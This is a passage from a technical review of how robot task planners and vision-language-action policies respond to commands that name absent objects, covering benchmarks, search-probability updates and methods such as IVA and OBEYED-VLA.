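| Fetch the juice from the laundry room | No laundry room | The juice is already in the kitchen | No |
| Fetch the remote control from the side table | No remote control in the house | Not on the side tables; where is it? | Yes |
| Take the briefcase out of the cabinet | No briefcase in the house | What colour or size is it? | No |
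| Turn on the book | A book has no switch | Plans to turn on a lamp | No |
| Put the refrigerator in the microwave | It doesn't fit | Impractical because of its size; what do you want to achieve? | Yes |
| Take a book upstairs without using the stairs | Every route uses the stairs | The only route uses the stairs; go ahead? | Yes |
| Fetch the laptop from the 4th floor | No 4th floor | No laptops found on the 4th floor | No |
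| Bring five books | Only three in the room | Found three; bring those? | Yes |

Six of the ten responses name the problem. The laundry-room reply does not, but it is still useful because the user learns that the juice is already in the kitchen, where they wanted it. The briefcase reply is worse because the robot asks for a colour or size, which won't help it find a briefcase that doesn't exist and suggests that it has several to choose from. The laptop reply implies that the building has a 4th floor. It also doesn't mention the laptop in the home office on Floor C, which the robot could have looked up, since a feasible task in the same house uses it.

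The lamp is a silent substitution, though a reasonable guess. The user wanted to read before bed and may have said "book" by mistake. A check against the record would not catch the substitution, because the lamp is in the record, just as the shower was on the list in HEAL.

Ten commands in one house are too few to estimate how often OntoPlan would get this right. The experiment also doesn't show how often OntoPlan asks needless questions. In the test on feasible tasks, an automatic message told it to stop asking and make reasonable assumptions. The paper does not report how often this message was needed.

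### SG-CoT: an empty lookup and a question about it

*Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning* (Rana, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes SG-CoT, which builds its record from a camera image. A vision-language model lists the objects on a table with their attributes, such as colour, and their relations, such as "inside". The planner starts with the command, the names of the detected objects and the types of attribute and relation it can ask about, and has to look up the details.

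In a published example, the user wants a blue block put in a purple bowl. The planner looks for a purple bowl and finds none. It then calls "ask_absence", a function used only for reporting missing objects, to say that it cannot find a purple bowl and ask where to put the block instead. The user suggests the green bowl, and the planner looks that up too before it moves anything.

Rana and colleagues removed the target object in 100 simulated trials. In the table, "noticed" means the planner asked a question. "Solved" means it also identified the missing object as the problem and then completed the task.

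| Planner | Noticed, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Solved, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Noticed, Qwen3-VL-2B | Solved, Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG-CoT | 96% | 86% | 90% | 80% |
| SG-CoT, one lookup only | 71% | 45% | 60% | 42% |
| SG-CoT, whole record in the prompt | 44% | 36% | 32% | 26% |
| Inner Monologue | 81% | 48% | 67% | 52% |
| ProgPrompt | 48% | 31% | 33% | 28% |

With the whole record in the prompt, Gemini detected fewer than half of the missing objects, although it had the same information. In OntoPlan's tests, putting the whole scene in the prompt lowered success on feasible tasks only from 89% to 87%. Looking things up may therefore matter more for detecting absent objects than for finding present ones. This is only a suggestion, because the two systems differ in other ways, but it is consistent with the trouble with negation that Chen and colleagues saw in NLMap.

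The score for solving a task depends on the category the planner assigns to its question. If the category is right, the simulation supplies the missing target, even if the question is badly worded. OntoPlan's request for the colour of the briefcase might have passed if it came with the right category.

SG-CoT may also ask unnecessary questions. The paper includes 100 trials with clear commands but does not report their results separately. If the overall scores are plain averages of the four groups, SG-CoT with Gemini chose the correct actions for about 48% of the clear commands, compared with about 58% for Inner Monologue. The overall success rates imply a higher figure for SG-CoT, about 77%. The paper does not show whether SG-CoT failed on the remaining clear commands because it asked needless questions or because it chose wrong actions.

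### When "not listed" does not mean "not there"

OntoPlan's record is complete because the researchers filled it from the annotations of the test scenes, so the system could have told the user that there was no skateboard in the house. A real robot has seen only part of a home. Its record may lack the glass because the robot has never opened the cupboard that holds it, or because its vision software missed it.

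Rana and colleagues tested a limited version of this problem with two robots that each saw part of a table. When the block was outside one robot's view, that robot had to ask the other. SG-CoT with Gemini succeeded in 75% of these trials, compared with 59% for ProgPrompt, the next best. But the block was always on the table, so the robots never had to decide whether it was out of view or missing.

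How much a failed search shows depends on how likely the object was to be there and how good the search was. If the object is present with probability *p*, and a search would find a present object with probability *s*, the chance that it is there after a failed search is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.8, this is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.30), or 32%. A search that finds 95% of present objects lowers it to about 10%.

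| Chance the object was there | After a failed 50% search | After a failed 80% search | After a failed 95% search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 8% | 2% |
| 70% | 54% | 32% | 10% |
| 95% | 90% | 79% | 49% |

People mostly ask for things they own, so the bottom row may be the most realistic for a household. In that case, a robot that said "there is no glass" after a failed 80% search would be wrong about four times in five, while "I can't find a glass" would always be true.

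Searching again does not always help. Two independent searches that each find 80% of the objects present would together find 96%, but if the robot missed the glass because it was in a closed cupboard, a second look at the counter will not reveal it.

### Counting only what the robot saw

A failed look should count against a place only as far as the robot actually saw it. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search*, build this into a search method called ECROM. For each surface, the robot estimates the share *c* that was in view. If *d* is the chance of recognising a visible object, then after a failed look ECROM multiplies its belief that the object is on that surface by

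1 − *d* × *c*

and rescales the results. A surface that was out of view has *c* = 0, so the look is no evidence against it.

The example below uses invented numbers, with *d* = 0.7. The robot sees the whole table and half the shelf, then opens the cupboard and inspects all of it.

| Where the glass might be | At the start | After looking at the table and shelf | After inspecting the cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
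| Table | 30% | 13% | 16% |
| Shelf | 20% | 18% | 22% |
| Closed cupboard | 20% | 28% | 10% |
| Nowhere in the room | 30% | 42% | 52% |

After the first look, the cupboard becomes the most likely location, even though the robot has learned nothing about it directly. *Enhancing Object Search in Indoor Spaces via Personalized Object-factored Ontologies* (2025) describes a simpler update: after one failed look, the robot sets the probability that the object is in that place to zero. A robot using this update would never go back for a glass it had overlooked.

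Robots often overlook an object that is in view. In ten simulated homes, Wang and colleagues estimated the chance that a single view containing the object would end the search. It ranged from 5% to 73% depending on the home, partly because they counted an object as visible even when it took up only a few pixels. A search with an 80% chance of finding the object would therefore usually need several views.

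ECROM has no equivalent of the table's bottom row. It assigns all its probability to places in the home, so it can conclude that the object is probably on another shelf but never that it is absent. In 22 of 150 simulated searches the object was not in the home, and ECROM travelled its full allowance of 120 metres every time. Some simpler methods stopped after 58 to 81 metres on average, but only because they had run out of places to try. All of them scored zero on these searches because the test had no way to answer "absent". Object-search tests typically don't allow that answer. In *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026), for example, a search ends when the robot accepts an object or runs out of steps, and running out counts as failure.

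Long before language-model planners, robots could represent the possibility that a target was absent. *Combining Answer Set Programming and POMDPs for Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2013) describes a mobile robot that keeps updating the probability that its target does not exist. *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (Koh, Dinesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm with separate hypotheses that its target is present but unseen and that it is absent. The arm can change its viewpoint, lift the cover off a container, grasp an object or defer, which means giving up without grasping anything.

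The system handled all five simulated trials with an absent target correctly when it had the defer action, and failed all five when it didn't. But a robot that gives up readily will also do well on absent targets. ActPerMoMa, one of the comparison methods, got all five right but succeeded in only one of its other 19 trials, while Koh and colleagues' system succeeded in 14 of its other 20. On the real robot, their system wrongly gave up in all five trials in which the researchers made the software report that a change of viewpoint had failed.

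Koh and colleagues say that deferring does not certify that the target is absent. Their system cannot count a view without the target as evidence of absence, so looking at the wrong objects never makes "absent" more likely relative to "unseen".

### How agents decide to stop searching

*VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the decision to stop. An agent in a simulated building receives an instruction such as "go to the laundry room and sit on the stool." It has to reach the room, search it, and either identify the object or answer NOT-FOUND. Half of the instructions name an object that is in the room. For the other half, a language model replaced the object with a plausible one that was not there, and an image model checked every view of the room for it. People who reviewed a sample of the instructions found errors in less than 2% of them.

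The agents stop for different reasons. DUET learned from example routes, which contain no explicit signal that a search is complete, and it often stops too early. NavGPT and MapGPT leave the decision to stop to a language model. The researchers' own agent, ROAM, answers FOUND if an object detector's confidence reaches 0.75. It can answer NOT-FOUND when the language model judges that it has searched enough, when no unvisited viewpoints are left, or when its exploration budget runs out. ROAM gives the same answer when it runs out of budget as when it has visited every viewpoint, although running out of budget is much weaker evidence that the object is absent.

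The final column is calculated from the two before it.

| Agent | Share of the room's objects seen | Reached the room | Reached it and answered correctly | Correct once in the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 83% | 62.6% | 41.4% | 66% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 82% | 58.6% | 37.6% | 64% |
| DUET | 70% | 53.8% | 33.8% | 63% |
| MapGPT | 63% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 47% |
| NavGPT | 59% | 8.2% | 5.4% | 66% |

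Guessing would be right about half the time, so even the best agents were not much better than chance once they had reached the room. Longer searches did not help much either. With GPT-4o, ROAM travelled more than twice as far inside the room as it did with GPT-3.5, but saw hardly any more of the objects. These are old models, and newer ones would probably do better.

Su and colleagues also traced the causes of ROAM's false NOT-FOUND answers, given when the object was in the room. In 55.7% of them, ROAM had failed to reach the right room. Another 31.0% came from problems recognising the object, and 13.3% from poor control of the search. OntoPlan made a similar mistake even though its record of the scene was complete. When a user mentioned the pillows in John's room, it took the playroom to be John's and reported that there were no pillows there. Because the report named the room, the user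 could correct the mistake.

The report should also say which parts of the room the robot inspected. The navigation system *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) prompts its agent to distinguish a room it has crossed from one whose surfaces it has examined. A robot that drove through the kitchen without opening anything should not list the kitchen as searched.

To decide when to stop searching, a robot only has to judge whether another look is worth the time, not whether the glass exists. In the invented example, inspecting the cupboard has a 28% × 0.7, or 19%, chance of finding the glass. If finding it would save the user five minutes, the look is worth up to about 58 seconds. After that, the best remaining option is to look at the shelf again, this time at all of it, with a 16% chance of success. That look is worth about 47 seconds, so if it would take a minute, the robot should ask the user instead. ROAM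 has no such option, because it ends the task as soon as it answers NOT-FOUND.

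## Robot policies that reach for something even when the object is absent

ROAM can end a failed search by answering NOT-FOUND, and a planner that writes sentences can report that there is no glass. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy usually can't do either, because it outputs only movements, typically in short batches called action chunks. Some policies generate the numbers for a movement one after another, much as a language model generates words, while others start from random noise and refine it into a smooth path. Both kinds come closest to refusing when they output a chunk that keeps the arm still.

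Policies rarely learn to output a chunk of actions that keeps the robot still. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training data. Each demonstration begins with a command and ends when the robot has completed it, and some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still. The data therefore contain no example in which the right response is to wait. The usual tests don't reveal this problem because they report only how often a policy completes its assigned task.

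This also affects planners, since some, such as Gemini Robotics ER 2, pass their steps to a VLA policy. If the step is "pick up the glass" and there is no glass, the policy is likely to pick up something else.

### What the arm does when the object is gone

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and many policies complete more than 90% of them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, argue that much of this success comes from memorization, because the test scenes differ from the training scenes only in tiny shifts of the objects' positions. In one task, the robot puts a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing altogether, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle normally stood. Changing the command to "xxx" barely changed the arm's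 movement. These are single illustrated examples, and the paper gives no rates for them.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) give rates for a similar test in *InstructMove*. They fine-tuned π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, on simulated demonstrations of picking up named objects. Each test scene held a target and five objects of other kinds. The researchers kept 100 scenes fixed and changed only the command.

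| Command | What counted | Reached | Lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the original target | That object | 74% | 48% |
| Names another visible object | That object | 72% | 53% |
| Says only "object" | Any object | 100% | 66% |
| Empty | Any object | 100% | 64% |
| Names an absent object | Any object | 99% | 66% |

When the command named an absent object, the arm behaved almost exactly as it did with no command. When Zhao and colleagues named a different visible object, the arm went to that one about as often as it had gone to the original. The command therefore influenced which object the arm went for but hardly affected whether it went for one. The 66% and the 48% are not directly comparable, partly because runs with a valid target could end as soon as the robot lifted it, while the others ran for the full time.

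Real robot arms do this too. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) put a single grocery item on a table, such as ketchup, and asked for a different one, such as mustard. They tried each pairing of four items 20 times. Three policies from the π0 family picked up the wrong item in most pairings, often more than 75% of the time. The team had fine-tuned them on scenes where the only item on the table was the one named in the command, so a policy could do well in training without using the item's name.

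Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, tested eight policies on altered LIBERO commands. In one group, they replaced an object in the command with something absent or matching nothing in the scene, left the scene unchanged, and checked whether the robot completed the original task anyway. These are the results for four of the policies.

| Policy | Task completed, valid command | Original task completed, altered command | Approach to the original object |
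|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.8% | 32.0% | 88.1% |
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 76.8% | 91.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 93.8% | 78.5% | 94.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% | 79.0% | 94.5% |

The last column gives the distance the gripper moves toward the object after the altered command, as a percentage of the distance after the valid one. If it gets 30 cm closer to the bowl after the valid command and 27 cm closer after the altered one, the approach is 90%.

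OpenVLA completed the original task only 32.0% of the time, the lowest rate in the table, but its arm still made 88.1% of the usual approach on average. Even if every completed run had a full approach, the other runs would have to average about 82%, so most of them were probably failed attempts at the original task. Hou and colleagues call this pattern Failed Persistence. Because of it, a low success rate on infeasible commands is poor evidence that a policy is declining them.

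The last column somewhat overstates the problem, because the group includes commands in which only the destination was absent. A robot told to put the bowl on a tray that isn't there has some reason to move towards the bowl.

### Grasping a replacement or repeating a movement

A policy that grasps the soup instead of the salad dressing may have reached for the soup because it was a graspable object in view, or it may have repeated a movement from training that happened to end where the soup now stood. In either case, the result looks like SayCan bringing a lemonade instead of a cola.

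Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separate these explanations by recording where the gripper first closes. They tested six policies on LIBERO scenes in which the requested object had swapped places with another. Five of them closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 runs, and never on the object itself. They grasped the other object only because it was now in that position. The sixth, π0.5, went to the old position in 121 of 200 runs and reached the requested object in 42.

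The robot could be reaching for the old position because the scene looks like the one in training, or because the command names an object that always stood there. To find out which, the researchers kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. The table shows where the gripper first closed.

| Policy | Runs | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's place in training | Requested object | Elsewhere |
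|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly did what the robot usually does in that scene, which Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut. The π0 family mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in training. The researchers call this an instruction shortcut, because the command triggers movement to a learned location.

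Better vision alone would not fix the instruction shortcut. When an object moved, π0.5's processing of its name drew on the object's new position in the image 6.4 times as strongly as on the average part of the image, but the arm still usually went to the old place. The command can affect π0.5's movement either directly or through the object's location in the image. With both routes open, the gripper reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs (a stricter count than the one that gave 42). Blocking the route through the image reduced that number to 0, and blocking the direct route instead raised it to 64.

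They turned this into a correction that needs no further training. π0.5 produces a movement by adjusting random noise in steps. At each step, the program calculates the adjustment with both routes open, *v*, and again with each route blocked. The differences give the effect of the route through the image, *v*ᵢ, and of the direct route, *v*ₙ. The robot then uses

*v* + 5*v*ᵢ − *v*ₙ

On ten tasks with swapped objects, the arm reached the right object in 52.6% of runs with the correction, up from 22.0%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%.

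Zhang and colleagues moved objects but did not remove them, so their results bear only indirectly on absent ones. The results are consistent with Zhou and colleagues' example of the gripper closing on air. If the dressing is not in the image, the direct route can still supply its old position. The correction might weaken this effect, but it changes where the arm goes and does nothing to keep the arm still.

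But repeated movements can't explain the InstructMove results, because π0.5 had not seen those layouts in training. To lift something in 66 of 100 scenes, the arm must have located objects by sight. Policies evidently tend to repeat a movement when object positions are fixed, as in LIBERO, whereas π0.5 grasped a replacement when layouts varied. Training on more varied layouts should therefore reduce grasps at empty air, but the user may get an unrelated object instead.

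### Trying to keep the arm still

Jang and colleagues tested whether policies start moving, using a simulated LIBERO kitchen with ten possible tasks and 200 starting arrangements. A run counted as "not started" only if the arm stayed within 5 cm of its initial position, touched nothing and completed nothing.

When given an empty command, all six policies moved in every run. Five of them completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs, depending on the policy. A version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 that the researchers had fine-tuned turned on the stove in 45 of the 200 runs.

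The same version of GR00T received six commands that named absent objects, such as "open the refrigerator door" and "turn on the television". It started moving every time and completed some other task in 63.5% of runs. When told to do something impossible with an object that was present, such as "eat the cream cheese", it completed a task in 61.0% of runs, and NVIDIA's own version did so in 73.0%. When the command named a different feasible task, the two versions completed that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of runs. As in InstructMove, the command affected which task the robot attempted but not whether it acted.

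Jang and colleagues then tried three ways to keep the policies from starting to move. The simplest was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the command. This stopped none of the six policies, and SmolVLA's success on valid commands fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. No such sentence appeared in the policies' training data, so they seem to have processed it as part of the task. Hou and colleagues got a similar result with a prompt to check whether the command made sense. Across all their types of conflict, it reduced π0-FAST's completion of the original task by 20.8 percentage points, but it also reduced success on valid commands by 38.8 points. Prompting works much better on language-model planners than on these policies.

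Another method was a gate that compares two action chunks before the robot moves, one for the actual command and one for an empty command. The gate calculates the average difference *d* between them and keeps the arm still unless

*d* > *τ*

The threshold *τ* is based on how much the policy's output varies by chance when the command stays the same. For the fine-tuned GR00T, *τ* was 1.179. The median difference was 0.227 for "do something" and 2.670 for valid commands, so the two were easy to separate. The gate held five of the six policies still in at least 96% of runs with an empty, vague or meaningless command, and wrongly blocked at most 5% of valid commands. With π0.5, it blocked 22.0% of valid commands and let through 34.0% of the runs with "xxx".

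The researchers did not test the gate on commands that name absent objects. It would probably let many of them through, because it checks whether a command changes the robot's first movement, not whether the robot can carry out the command. If "turn on the television" sends the arm towards the stove, the first movement may differ enough from the one for an empty command to open the gate.

For the third method, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T again, replacing the command in about 15% of the training samples with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters. The target for these samples was to hold still. They repeated the training with three different random seeds. In 1,800 runs with an empty, vague or meaningless command, none of the resulting policies completed a task, and they hardly ever touched anything. Their arms often drifted by more than 5 cm, so many of these runs still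 counted as starts under the strict definition.

The extra training made no difference on commands that named absent objects. All three policies started moving every time and completed a task in 66% to 70% of runs, about the same as before. They had learned to hold still when the words did not sound like a task, but a command like "turn on the television" sounds like one. The researchers tried no other method on absent objects, and the training data for this one had no examples of them, so it is still unknown whether a policy can learn to decline such commands from data that include them.

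### IVA: training a policy to say what is missing

*Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) did include them. Its system, Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA), builds on LLARVA, a policy that generates movements with a multimodal language model. Because that model can also generate sentences, the researchers could train it to reply in words when it should not move.

They used nine tasks from RLBench, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 800 training episodes per task. Some of the commands had a false premise, meaning that they referred to something that was not in the scene. There were two kinds:

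- **Plausible requests** name an object from a related task. In a scene with a jar to close, the command might be to close the blue safe. IVA should answer, "I don't see a safe in the current scene. Do you mean jar?"
- **Absurd requests** name something that could not belong in the scene. In the drawer task, the command might be "open the top elephant". IVA should say that it can't find an elephant and end the interaction.

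About 20% of the training episodes contained an absurd request. About 65% contained plausible false requests, but only in a tenth of their steps, so these made up roughly 6.5% of all steps, and most of the training was still about moving the arm.

Offering the jar makes sense if the user said the wrong word, but not if they want a safe closed. IVA learned to suggest the object that belongs to the task. One published reply offers the jar to a user who asked for a tree, and the paper lists that request among the plausible ones. IVA phrases its suggestion as a question, so a real user could say no, but the test had no user to answer. The test counted a plausible request as handled if IVA switched to the right object.

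Hsieh and colleagues tested 25 episodes of each task, with the objects in random positions. IVA detected all the plausible false requests. LLARVA detected no false requests, plausible or absurd, as expected, because it had not been trained to object to them. The table shows how often IVA detected absurd requests and how often each policy completed valid ones.

| Task | Absurd requests detected, IVA | Valid commands completed, IVA | Valid commands completed, LLARVA |
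|---|---|---|---|
| Take meat off grill | 100% | 16% | 4% |
| Open drawer | 80% | 32% | 40% |
| Push buttons | 100% | 36% | 32% |
| Put money in safe | 100% | 28% | 40% |
| Reach and drag | 100% | 60% | 44% |
| Slide block | 100% | 92% | 88% |
| Sweep to dustpan | 100% | 88% | 60% |
| Turn tap | 80% | 32% | 40% |
| Close jar | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The absurd requests average 95.6%. The paper's text gives 97.78% for them, but that appears to be the average of both kinds of request ((100 + 95.6) / 2 = 97.8). The abstract also reports a 50.78% increase in successful responses to false premises, which is close to the gain in the overall score, from about 19% to 70%. The overall score averages valid and false commands.

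On valid commands, IVA succeeded 42.67% of the time and LLARVA 38.67%. The margins of error are more than eight percentage points, so the difference is not evidence that learning to decline made the policy better or worse. IVA did worse than LLARVA on three tasks, by two or three episodes out of 25 on each, which could easily be chance.

The low success rates make false refusals hard to assess. If IVA fails to open a drawer, it may have moved badly or wrongly claimed that there was no drawer, and the paper does not separate the two. On the block task, it completed 92% of the valid commands, so it can't have refused more than 8% of them. On the jar task, it completed none, so if a user had asked for the safe and agreed to the jar instead, IVA would have asked the right question and then failed the task.

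The perfect detection rate may also be partly due to how simple the test was. It had only nine tasks, each with its own recognisable scene, and the requests were short and followed templates. A model could do very well by recognising the jar scene and objecting to any noun other than "jar", without searching the image for a safe. Such a model might also reject a request for another object that was in the scene. A harder test would put several objects in each scene, ask for each of them in turn, and then remove one. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that real requests are longer and more ambiguous, and they did not test IVA on a real robot.

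### Showing the policy only the requested object

Vo and colleagues took a different approach with OBEYED-VLA, which they tested on a real arm. They did not train the policy to decline. They put another program in front of it that removes everything irrelevant from the camera images:

1. A language model reads the command and lists the objects it involves, such as the mustard and the bin.
2. An image program outlines every object on the table and puts a number on each.
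3. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, picks the numbers that match the listed objects.
4. The system blanks out everything else and turns what remains into a depth image, which shows shape and distance but no colour.
5. The policy receives this image and generates the movement.

If there is ketchup on the table and the user asks for mustard, Qwen3-VL should select only the bin, so the policy has no bottle in view to grasp. This prevents the error by controlling what is in view, without changing the policy's tendency to grasp whatever is there.

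To test absent targets, the researchers placed one object on the table, asked for a different one, and counted the trial as a success if the arm picked nothing up. They ran 100 trials with each policy.

| Policy | Picked nothing up |
|---|---|
| OBEYED-VLA, with π0 or π0-FAST | about 95% |
| π0.5 | at most about 40% |
| π0, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5 | about 10–15% |

OBEYED-VLA also did well on valid commands, so it did not get this score by never moving. With seven other objects on the table, it picked up the right one around 80% of the time, while the ordinary policies did so less than 10% of the time. Once optimised, the extra processing lengthened an average run with π0 from 26.5 to 29.8 seconds.

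The comparison slightly favors OBEYED-VLA. All the policies trained on scenes with a single object, so the ordinary ones had little need to use the object's name. They might have done better after training on crowded tables, but that still wouldn't have taught them what to do when the object is missing. OBEYED-VLA's decision depends on Qwen3-VL. If Qwen3-VL matches "mustard" to the ketchup bottle, the policy will pick up the ketchup. A table with only one bottle, which doesn't resemble the requested item, is also an easier case than a shelf of similar sauces.

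OBEYED-VLA's 95% and IVA's 100% measure different things. IVA had to name the missing object in a simulated scene, while OBEYED-VLA, tested on a real robot, only had to leave the wrong object alone. Like a planner that returns an empty list, OBEYED-VLA doesn't tell the user that the mustard is missing.

This should be fairly easy to fix. The program in front of the policy already has the name of the requested object and the result of the match. If nothing matches, the program could hold the arm still and report that it found no mustard, so the policy itself would not need to learn to produce language.
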